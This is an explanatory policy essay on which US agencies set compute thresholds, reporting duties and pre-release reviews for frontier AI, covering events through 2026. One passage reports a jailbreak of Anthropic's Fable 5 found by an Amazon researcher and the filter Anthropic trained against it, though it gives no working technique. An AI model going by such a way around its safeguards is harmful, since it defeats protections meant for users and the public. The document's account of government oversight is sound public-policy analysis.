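# Which Government Body Should Set Compute Rules for Frontier AI Training

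## What are compute-related rules, and what must a body be able to do to set them?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and engineers call the total *training compute*. Since 2023, governments have used this total to decide which AI developers have special legal duties. A law of this sort sets a threshold, and developers whose models exceed it may have to notify a public office, test the model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft and report serious accidents. Other developers have few or no extra duties. Most models that have exceeded the thresholds governments chose have been *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

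More than one part of a government can plausibly claim the job of choosing a compute threshold or acting on it. For instance, a trade department may already track advanced chips, while a security service knows more about the weapons and cyberattacks that worry ministers.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called *parameters*. During training, a computer feeds the model text split into *tokens* (words or fragments of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training.

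That total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second. Over a week at that speed, it would do about 1.9×10²⁰ FLOP in total. The distinction matters legally because some rules apply to the total and others to the speed.

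For many language models there is a simple estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Reading the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about 4 more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula to developers for "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. In a "sparse" model only some of the parameters are active at a time, so using the full count in the formula overstates the compute.

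Take a model with 500 billion parameters (5×10¹¹) and 40 trillion training tokens (4×10¹³):

6 × (5×10¹¹) × (4×10¹³) = 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP

The same total can be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reach. This example assumes the developer has 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, close to the 989 trillion that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. It also assumes 40% utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. The cluster then does 4×10¹⁹ useful operations a second and finishes in 3 million seconds, or just under 35 days.

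Two thresholds recur in the laws, the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10²⁶ FLOP that first appeared in US rules. The example run passes 10²⁵ before the end of its third day and 10²⁶ around day 29. It finishes at twelve times the European threshold but only 1.2 times the American one. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer who reports 1.2×10²⁶ might have used anything from 0.84×10²⁶ to 1.56×10²⁶. An honest developer could therefore be unsure whether the run exceeded 10²⁶, though it clearly exceeded 10²⁵.

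### Three kinds of rule

The best-known compute rules are thresholds that trigger duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Other fields also use thresholds. For example, US law treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve watches them more closely. In the EU, a developer whose model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure.

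Other rules demand **reports on training runs and large clusters**. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to collect both. The department's export-control office drafted the details in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies developing certain powerful models, or showing an intent to, would report to the government on an ongoing basis, and so would anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster. (President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.)

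Unlike the model rule, which counts total operations, the cluster rule is based on speed. The order set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for machines in one data centre with fast links between them. The example cluster, with 100,000 chips each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaches exactly that speed. Neither utilisation nor what the owner has trained so far affects whether the rule applies. As Heim and Koessler point out, a rule like this covers anyone who merely possesses the machines, which can run finished models as well as train new ones.

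The remaining kind is **identity checks on cloud customers**. Developers can rent chips from cloud companies instead of owning them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, providers would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and identify each account's ultimate owners. They would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer arranged to train a large model, whether directly or through a reseller. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) wrote that the proposal rested partly on an order about verifying foreign cloud accounts that President Trump signed in January 2021, during his first term. The AGORA database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of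 the document, still listed it as a proposal.

The three kinds of rule therefore apply to different businesses. A threshold applies to a model's developer, a cluster report may apply to a data-centre owner that develops no models, and an identity check applies to a company that rents out computers and may not know what its customers are doing with them. An agency with authority over one of these groups may have none over the others.

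### Why count compute at all?

Governments worry about what a model can do, for example whether it could help someone break into a power grid. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that rules based on a model's abilities would be more direct than rules based on compute. But developers and governments often discover those abilities only after training, or even after release, and by then someone may have misused the model or stolen it.

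A training run's compute can be estimated much earlier. The 1.2×10²⁶ figure above was calculated from two planned quantities, without a model. Companies already make such calculations to budget for chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer can be reasonably sure one to three weeks before the main training run begins that it will cross a threshold. The study proposes a first notice slightly earlier, when the company commits the chips, which it puts at three to four weeks before the run. Both figures are uncertain because the study had little public information about how companies plan and relied partly on informal talks with employees.

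A law can also sensibly impose a wider range of duties if developers know early that it applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of training data. A rule can hardly require a developer to handle the data in a certain way if the developer doesn't learn that the rule applies until the model is in use.

The other main attraction is that few firms can reach these levels. The example run takes about 83 million chip-hours. Heim and Koessler assumed that renting an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, a price they called optimistic. At that price, the run costs roughly $150 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. University groups and most start-ups spend nowhere near that much, and the firms that do can afford the cost of complying with some rules.

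In its last count, which ends in mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. The first it placed above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a cautious scenario of 10 and an aggressive one of 80. A separate study, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The number of models a regulator must oversee may grow much faster than the number of companies, because one company can own several models and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the frontier increasingly concentrated among a small number of organisations.

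Compute has smaller advantages too. It combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure. It is also fairly hard to game. A company can tune a model to score badly on a particular test, but cutting compute while using the same methods generally produces a weaker model. A cloud provider can often see how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code.

Heim and Koessler defend the use of compute but call it a very crude proxy for risk. They want it used only as a first filter, with closer testing of the models it catches. That seems the right way to read the laws as well, since somebody still has to examine the models that a threshold picks out.

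### Five tasks

Any system of compute rules has to assign five tasks: set the compute threshold, collect information, judge the risk, enforce the duties and revise the threshold.

**Setting the threshold** takes legal authority more than staff. It also requires deciding which compute to count. The European Commission tells developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best 10, the compute behind all 100 counts. Compute used for failed experiments and safety tests does not count. Heim and Koessler would count only *pre-training*, the large initial run, because developers repeatedly adjust finished models and would otherwise have to keep re-measuring. If a developer uses 9.5×10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and another 10²⁵ on later improvements, the model passes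 a 10²⁶ threshold under the Commission's method but not under Heim and Koessler's. Whoever writes the counting rule therefore partly sets the threshold, even if a legislature chose the headline figure.

A compute threshold may be set in a statute, a decree or an agency rule. A legislature must pass a statute and usually must also make any changes, unless the statute delegates that power. A president or cabinet can issue a decree quickly, but a successor can cancel it just as quickly, as happened to the 2023 US order after less than fifteen months. An agency rule normally requires a statute or order behind it and a round of public comment. A threshold can also appear in guidance, which is not binding but can still shape behaviour. The EU uses both statute and guidance. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵, while a lower figure of 10²³, which helps show whether a model counts as general-purpose,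 appears only in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission changed that lower figure between the consultation in spring 2025 and the final version that July.

**Collecting information** requires the power to compel answers, since developers increasingly keep parameter counts and dataset sizes to themselves. It also requires enough engineering skill to notice wrong answers. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report compute using both the model-based and hardware-based methods, so that the regulator can compare the results. If the developer in the example claimed 250 billion parameters instead of 500 billion, the formula would give 6×10²⁵, which is under 10²⁶. But the record of 100,000 chips running for 35 days would still give 1.2×10²⁶, and that twofold gap is far outside a 30% tolerance.

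Undeclared runs are harder to police. The same study suggests a register of large clusters, identity checks by cloud firms, protection for whistleblowers, and closer scrutiny of models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute. Cluster reports and cloud checks are therefore partly a way to enforce the threshold. Performance alone is weak evidence of compute. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from test scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to spot a model far above the threshold, but not to show that a model at 1.2 times the threshold is over it.

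**Judging the risk** takes a different skill. An office that handles forms competently may have nobody who knows how to test whether a model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testers need access to the model, computers to run it on, and sometimes secret information about the threat.

**Enforcing** means being able to make a company do what it would rather not. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had such powers since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, the office can demand information, ask for access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and ask it to withdraw the model from the market. The office prefers to start with technical talks.

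**Revising the number** is a separate task because the technology moves so fast. The *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it rises tenfold in just under two years, which leaves little time for a legislature to act. Erben and colleagues suggest a review twice a year, and Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the measure if compute stops being useful.

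One body may do all five tasks, or several may share them. Even the EU splits the work, although only the Commission can enforce these duties. Legislators set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and Article 51 of the AI Act leaves later changes to the Commission. A more divided regime might send the example developer's notice to a trade ministry and the model to a security agency for testing, and leave any fine to a third office. For that to work, the trade ministry needs permission to share the company's secrets, and the third office has to be willing to act on a test it did not run.

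## How did the US Commerce Department come to collect reports on AI training, and why did that end?

In January 2024 the US government began requiring some AI developers to report on their training runs, but it lost its mandate to do so a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oversaw the reporting. BIS is best known for export controls, the rules on which American goods and technologies need a licence to be sent abroad.

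BIS got the job mostly because it already had the power to make companies answer surveys. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so President Biden had to use existing powers. One was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, which lets the president collect information from companies to find out whether American industry can supply what national defence needs. As BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024), the president had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it on to BIS. The bureau had long used it to survey particular industries through compulsory questionnaires. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) found in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI, that BIS had last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994.

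*Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, suggested that the reports could also help with export control by giving the government early notice of technology it might want to keep from China. That may well have appealed to BIS, but the legal case BIS published was about defence supply and contained almost nothing on exports.

### What the order required

Section 4.2 of Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. One of the order's examples is helping non-experts make biological weapons.

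Developers had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the finished model's *weights* (its parameters), and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to report the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

The order used compute as a stand-in for that definition. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. With the chips, utilisation and rental price from the earlier example, 10²³ operations take about 69,000 chip-hours and cost around $125,000. A university laboratory could afford that, so the lower threshold could apply to a very different group of developers.

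Commerce had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence when it set or updated the conditions, but it didn't need their agreement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, was to write the red-teaming guidelines, and the Energy Department was to build tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, biological and other threats. BIS would receive the results of companies' tests of their own models, but Section 4.2 gave it no power to stop a training run or block a release.

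### The survey of 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Bullock and colleagues cite a public discussion that day in which the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said companies would have to tell her department every time they trained a new large language model, and to share the safety data.

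By September, major AI developers and compute providers had sent the department initial responses, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Very little else about the survey is public. In July 2024 Bullock and colleagues could find almost nothing about the requirements beyond the order itself, and BIS later described the survey as a pilot. Eight months after sending it, BIS said that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It gave such a wide range either because it was unsure or because it wanted to protect confidential answers.

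BIS probably learned more from the survey about plans than about finished models. It wrote in September 2024 that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold. Grok-3, the first model above the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, came out the month after President Trump revoked the order.

### The proposed rule, step by step

In September 2024 BIS proposed to turn the one-off survey into regular reporting. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, presented this as a continuation of its industry surveys.

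The duty would apply to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company training a model in China would not be covered.

Two activities would trigger a report. The first was any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and its definition of training included later fine-tuning as well as the initial run. BIS did not say whether a developer should add up separate runs on the same model, which could matter for a model just under the threshold. Biological models would get a separate survey.

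The second trigger was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large cluster. BIS kept the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second but raised the threshold for links between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so an owner couldn't avoid this trigger by spreading fast-linked machines over several sites. BIS specified speed "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds that chip makers often advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

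A company with either activity under way, or planned for the next six months, would have to email BIS by the next quarterly deadline (15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October). BIS would then send questions on the same subjects as the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm that every quarter for seven quarters.

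Suppose a company decides in March to start the 35-day run from the earlier example on 1 July. It notifies BIS by 15 April, and if BIS sends its questions promptly, the answers arrive in May, well before training starts. But if the company decides on 20 April and starts on 15 May, the run is over by 19 June and BIS first hears of it in July. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, raised this kind of problem in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* and wanted BIS to be able to request reports between the quarterly dates.

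BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is trivial for a company spending $150 million on a single run.

Because BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, it had to explain why a law about military supply allowed it to ask about safety tests. It answered that defence manufacturers would soon build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether enough models would be available, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. BIS added that it had to prepare the defence industry for hostile groups using the models to develop weapons. The argument is reasonable, but it makes public safety mainly a by-product of meeting military needs.

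### Should BIS have shared what it learned?

Two think tanks that commented on the proposal wanted BIS to work more closely with other bodies, but neither asked for another agency to replace it. IAPS recommended clear criteria for passing safety-critical information to other bodies. It went further by suggesting that BIS could sort incoming reports and send each to whoever could act on it. It also wanted a voluntary reporting channel for company employees and outsiders, who might know things a company had left out of its reports.

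The Center for Data Innovation raised a different complaint in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, a testing centre within NIST, was already drafting guidance that judged models by their abilities, and it urged BIS to align its rule with that approach instead of relying on compute. Two offices of the same department were using different tests to decide which models deserved attention. The Center also worried about open-source projects, where it can be unclear who "owns" a model's weights.

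Sharing the reports within the government seems feasible, since BIS already ran surveys at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA. Sharing them more widely would have been harder, because section 705 forbids publishing or disclosing confidential answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Companies might not have answered as fully without that protection, but it would also have made it hard for outside researchers to check how BIS used the reports.

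### Why the reporting ended

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a little over three months after the comment period on the proposed rule closed. The AGORA database listed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposal as unfinished in November 2024, and BIS appears never to have finalized or formally withdrawn it.

Bullock and colleagues describe opposition from Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups, who questioned whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reporting at all. The presidency then changed hands. The timetable also mattered, since BIS took more than ten months after the order to issue a proposal, leaving little time to finish before the election. Nothing on the public record suggests that a fight between agencies ended the reporting.

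The revocation removed BIS's instructions but did not change its power under section 705. The bureau could have tried to continue the survey on its own initiative, though that would have been odd under a president who had just cancelled the policy. The power was also due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed the act, which it had last extended in 2019.

A finished rule might not have fared much better, as the AI Diffusion Rule shows. BIS published this set of export controls on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy unlimited advanced chips, most other countries faced caps, and countries of concern could buy none. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning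 models whose developers do not publish the weights. BIS had regulated chips for years, but this rule extended export controls to the product of a training run.

Companies were due to start complying with parts of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Commerce formally rescinded the rule 18 months later. Until then, the model-weights control remained in the regulations, unenforced.

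Disagreement within the government probably contributed to this delay. BIS sent a draft replacement to other agencies for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. According to the Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld, the draft raised the possibility of requiring either security guarantees or foreign investment in American data centres for exports of 200,000 chips or more. A former official told her that the withdrawal likely reflected differing views within the administration about how to lead in AI and protect national security. A serving official said only that the rule had never been more than a draft. One unnamed former official is weak evidence of a split, but the next attempt made it obvious.

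### The rule that replaced it

BIS released an interim rule in November 2026 that finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. The interim rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In a press release, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. Agencies very rarely attribute their own regulations to others, and Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called it unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which relays a report from the *South China Morning Post*. The Commerce and Treasury secretaries had already disagreed in public, according to the same account.

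The new rule deals with computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A chip's score on this measure is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. A cluster at the 10²⁰ threshold in the old reporting proposal would need more than 100,000 of them.

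Exporters must also find out who a data centre's customers are. If the centre refuses to give enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.

This revives the idea of identity checks from the cloud-customer proposal of January 2024. That proposal rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad economic powers over foreign dealings during a declared emergency. Its test in Biden's order covered only runs that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster in a single data centre with a top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, so a customer who spread the work over several smaller clusters might have avoided it. Commerce appears never to have finished the proposed rule. The 2026 rule makes those who supply or run foreign data centres do the checking, and it requires no reports of individual training runs.

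### How far do existing laws reach?

Bullock and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a president could not build a full system of frontier AI oversight, with licences for hardware, training and release, without a new act of Congress. They thought several existing laws could support parts of such a system.

The reporting duty had a fairly strong legal basis. Critics argued that the Defense Production Act is about production rather than restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The memorandum rejects both points because section 705 doesn't require an emergency, and safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as any other step in manufacturing. Past surveys under the act had also examined the security of new technologies. But the memorandum expresses unease about making companies report indefinitely, because earlier surveys had each covered an industry at a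 single point in time. It also notes that President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to using section 705 in peacetime to collect this sort of data. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and after the revocation there was no longer an order to challenge.

Going beyond reports would require more aggressive powers. Title I of the same act lets the president give government contracts priority and allocate scarce materials. In theory, BIS could allocate chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, which would amount to a partial licensing system. According to the memorandum, this would be unprecedented and is unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and even during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used Title I to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to hold an industry back. A gentler option is section 708, which protects companies from antitrust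 suits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Willing developers could use it to agree on safety standards or on a slower pace for larger training runs.

Export law is stronger, at least where foreigners are involved. It can cover goods, software and data, and showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that in May 2025 BIS said existing controls can require a licence for chips used in training when the supplier knows the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In June 2026 Commerce went further and used export law, in an unpublished letter, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. But published material is generally exempt,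 so these controls do little to restrict a model that anyone can download.

Lawyers also doubt that export law covers everything in the November 2026 rule. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS issued the rule even though Congress has not passed the bill.

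So a future president could probably bring back the 2024 reports by order, if the Defense Production Act was in force, and could restrict much foreign access to chips and models. These laws provide no equally solid basis for a general requirement to test models before releasing them to Americans, with fines for developers that refuse. That would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

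## Who decides about frontier models inside the US government in 2026?

Congress has passed no law assigning authority over frontier models, so decisions about them depend on presidential orders, older statutes and who has influence with the president. At least eight federal offices influenced these decisions in 2026.

| Office | Where it sits | Its part in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; CAISSI since autumn) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Tests models that developers agree to share |
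| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Commerce Department | Can require a licence to export a model |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department | Its director decides which models the June order covers |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Helps design the tests and the review process |
| Treasury | A department of its own | Helps design them too, and leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
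| National Cyber Director | White House | Advises on the tests and on which models to cover |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House | Its head advises on the same matters |
| Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies | Has chaired the president's AI task force since October |

BIS is the only one of the eight that has forced a developer to take a model off the market, and it did so by treating access to the model as an export.

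### The order of 2 June

The administration spent 2025 removing AI rules. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress traces the administration's change of course to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose strong hacking abilities alarmed officials.

President Trump was due to sign an executive order in response on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand. According to CBS News, he said he disliked parts of it and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, mentions reports that David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's first "AI czar", had raised concerns.

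The final order, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The final order also has officials consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary instead of directly. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, because the final order was so similar to the draft.

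The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave three officials 60 days to design a classified way of testing models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The officials were the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (acting through NIST's director).

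The NSA's director has the final say on the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Before deciding, the director consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. The order doesn't include Commerce among those consulted and never mentions CAISI, which had been testing frontier models since the Biden administration.

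The order gives no reason for choosing the NSA, but the choice probably follows from the trigger, which is tested skill at cyberattack. The NSA spies on foreign computer systems and helps defend America's own, so its staff should know what a dangerous level of skill looks like, and they are used to keeping test material secret. Politics also mattered, as the order was a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who both wanted security to count for more in judging models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

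The law firm Ropes & Gray considered it significant that the government chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. Because the criteria are classified, they will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. The firm also expected foreign developers to hesitate before handing a model to an American spy agency.

The order does not use compute as a criterion, so a developer can no longer work out before training whether it will be covered. The test can only be run once there is a model to examine, and the threshold is secret, although the developer can ask the government about a model still in development. Unlike a compute threshold, a cyber test can catch a model that was trained with little compute but is very good at hacking. But it would not identify a model whose main danger was helping someone make a biological weapon.

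Section 3(c) rules out reading this part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department took two models off the market by other means. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5, its newest general release, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, offered to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily tell foreign users from American ones at that scale, so it disabled both models for everyone.

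Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately and require no public rulemaking. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the law and policy publication Just Security.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and a clause of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. He warned that military-intelligence users in those countries might obtain or use the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.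 But the restriction applied to all foreigners, so a hospital in Canada also lost access.

This began when an Amazon researcher reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, described the process that followed inside the administration as frenzied. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, that it had found only minor vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

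Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. The *Harvard Law Review* essay casts more doubt on that authority. For foreigners inside the United States, the letter depended on treating access as a "release" of technology. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the replies. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the rules don't count sharing the program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. That seems a strong argument against the letter's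 treatment of foreigners in the United States. One company sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

The decision also needed approval from unusually few offices. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but don't have to approve "is informed" letters.

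His comparison with licence applications did not settle whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies, which is in the same section of the Export Control Reform Act that Lutnick relied on. Four House members, two from each party, had asked about this in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

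Kessler said the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI, which seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, had little influence on the outcome. It attributed the decision to a contest among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Both accounts could be true, since officials can have a test result and still decide on other grounds.

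The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted all restrictions on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying the controls "are withdrawn". Anthropic had by then trained a filter that it said blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. Another department's letter had also cut off the NSA, the agency that was supposed to decide which models were dangerous. The NSA had been using the newest version of Mythos before it lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

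Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wanted a statute to set out the process, with clear, fair rules based on technical facts, and said this action met none of those standards.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, but did not publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports an official's view that the administration did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies on 4 August.

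Most of what outsiders know comes from people at or near that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" also seems broader than the cyber test in the June order. During the review of up to 30 days, companies' models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to send models close to their finished form. Various officials would take part, and no single office would be in charge.

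The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. This fits poorly with its purpose, because a check before release is more useful for open models than for closed ones. A company can withdraw a closed model or add a filter, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

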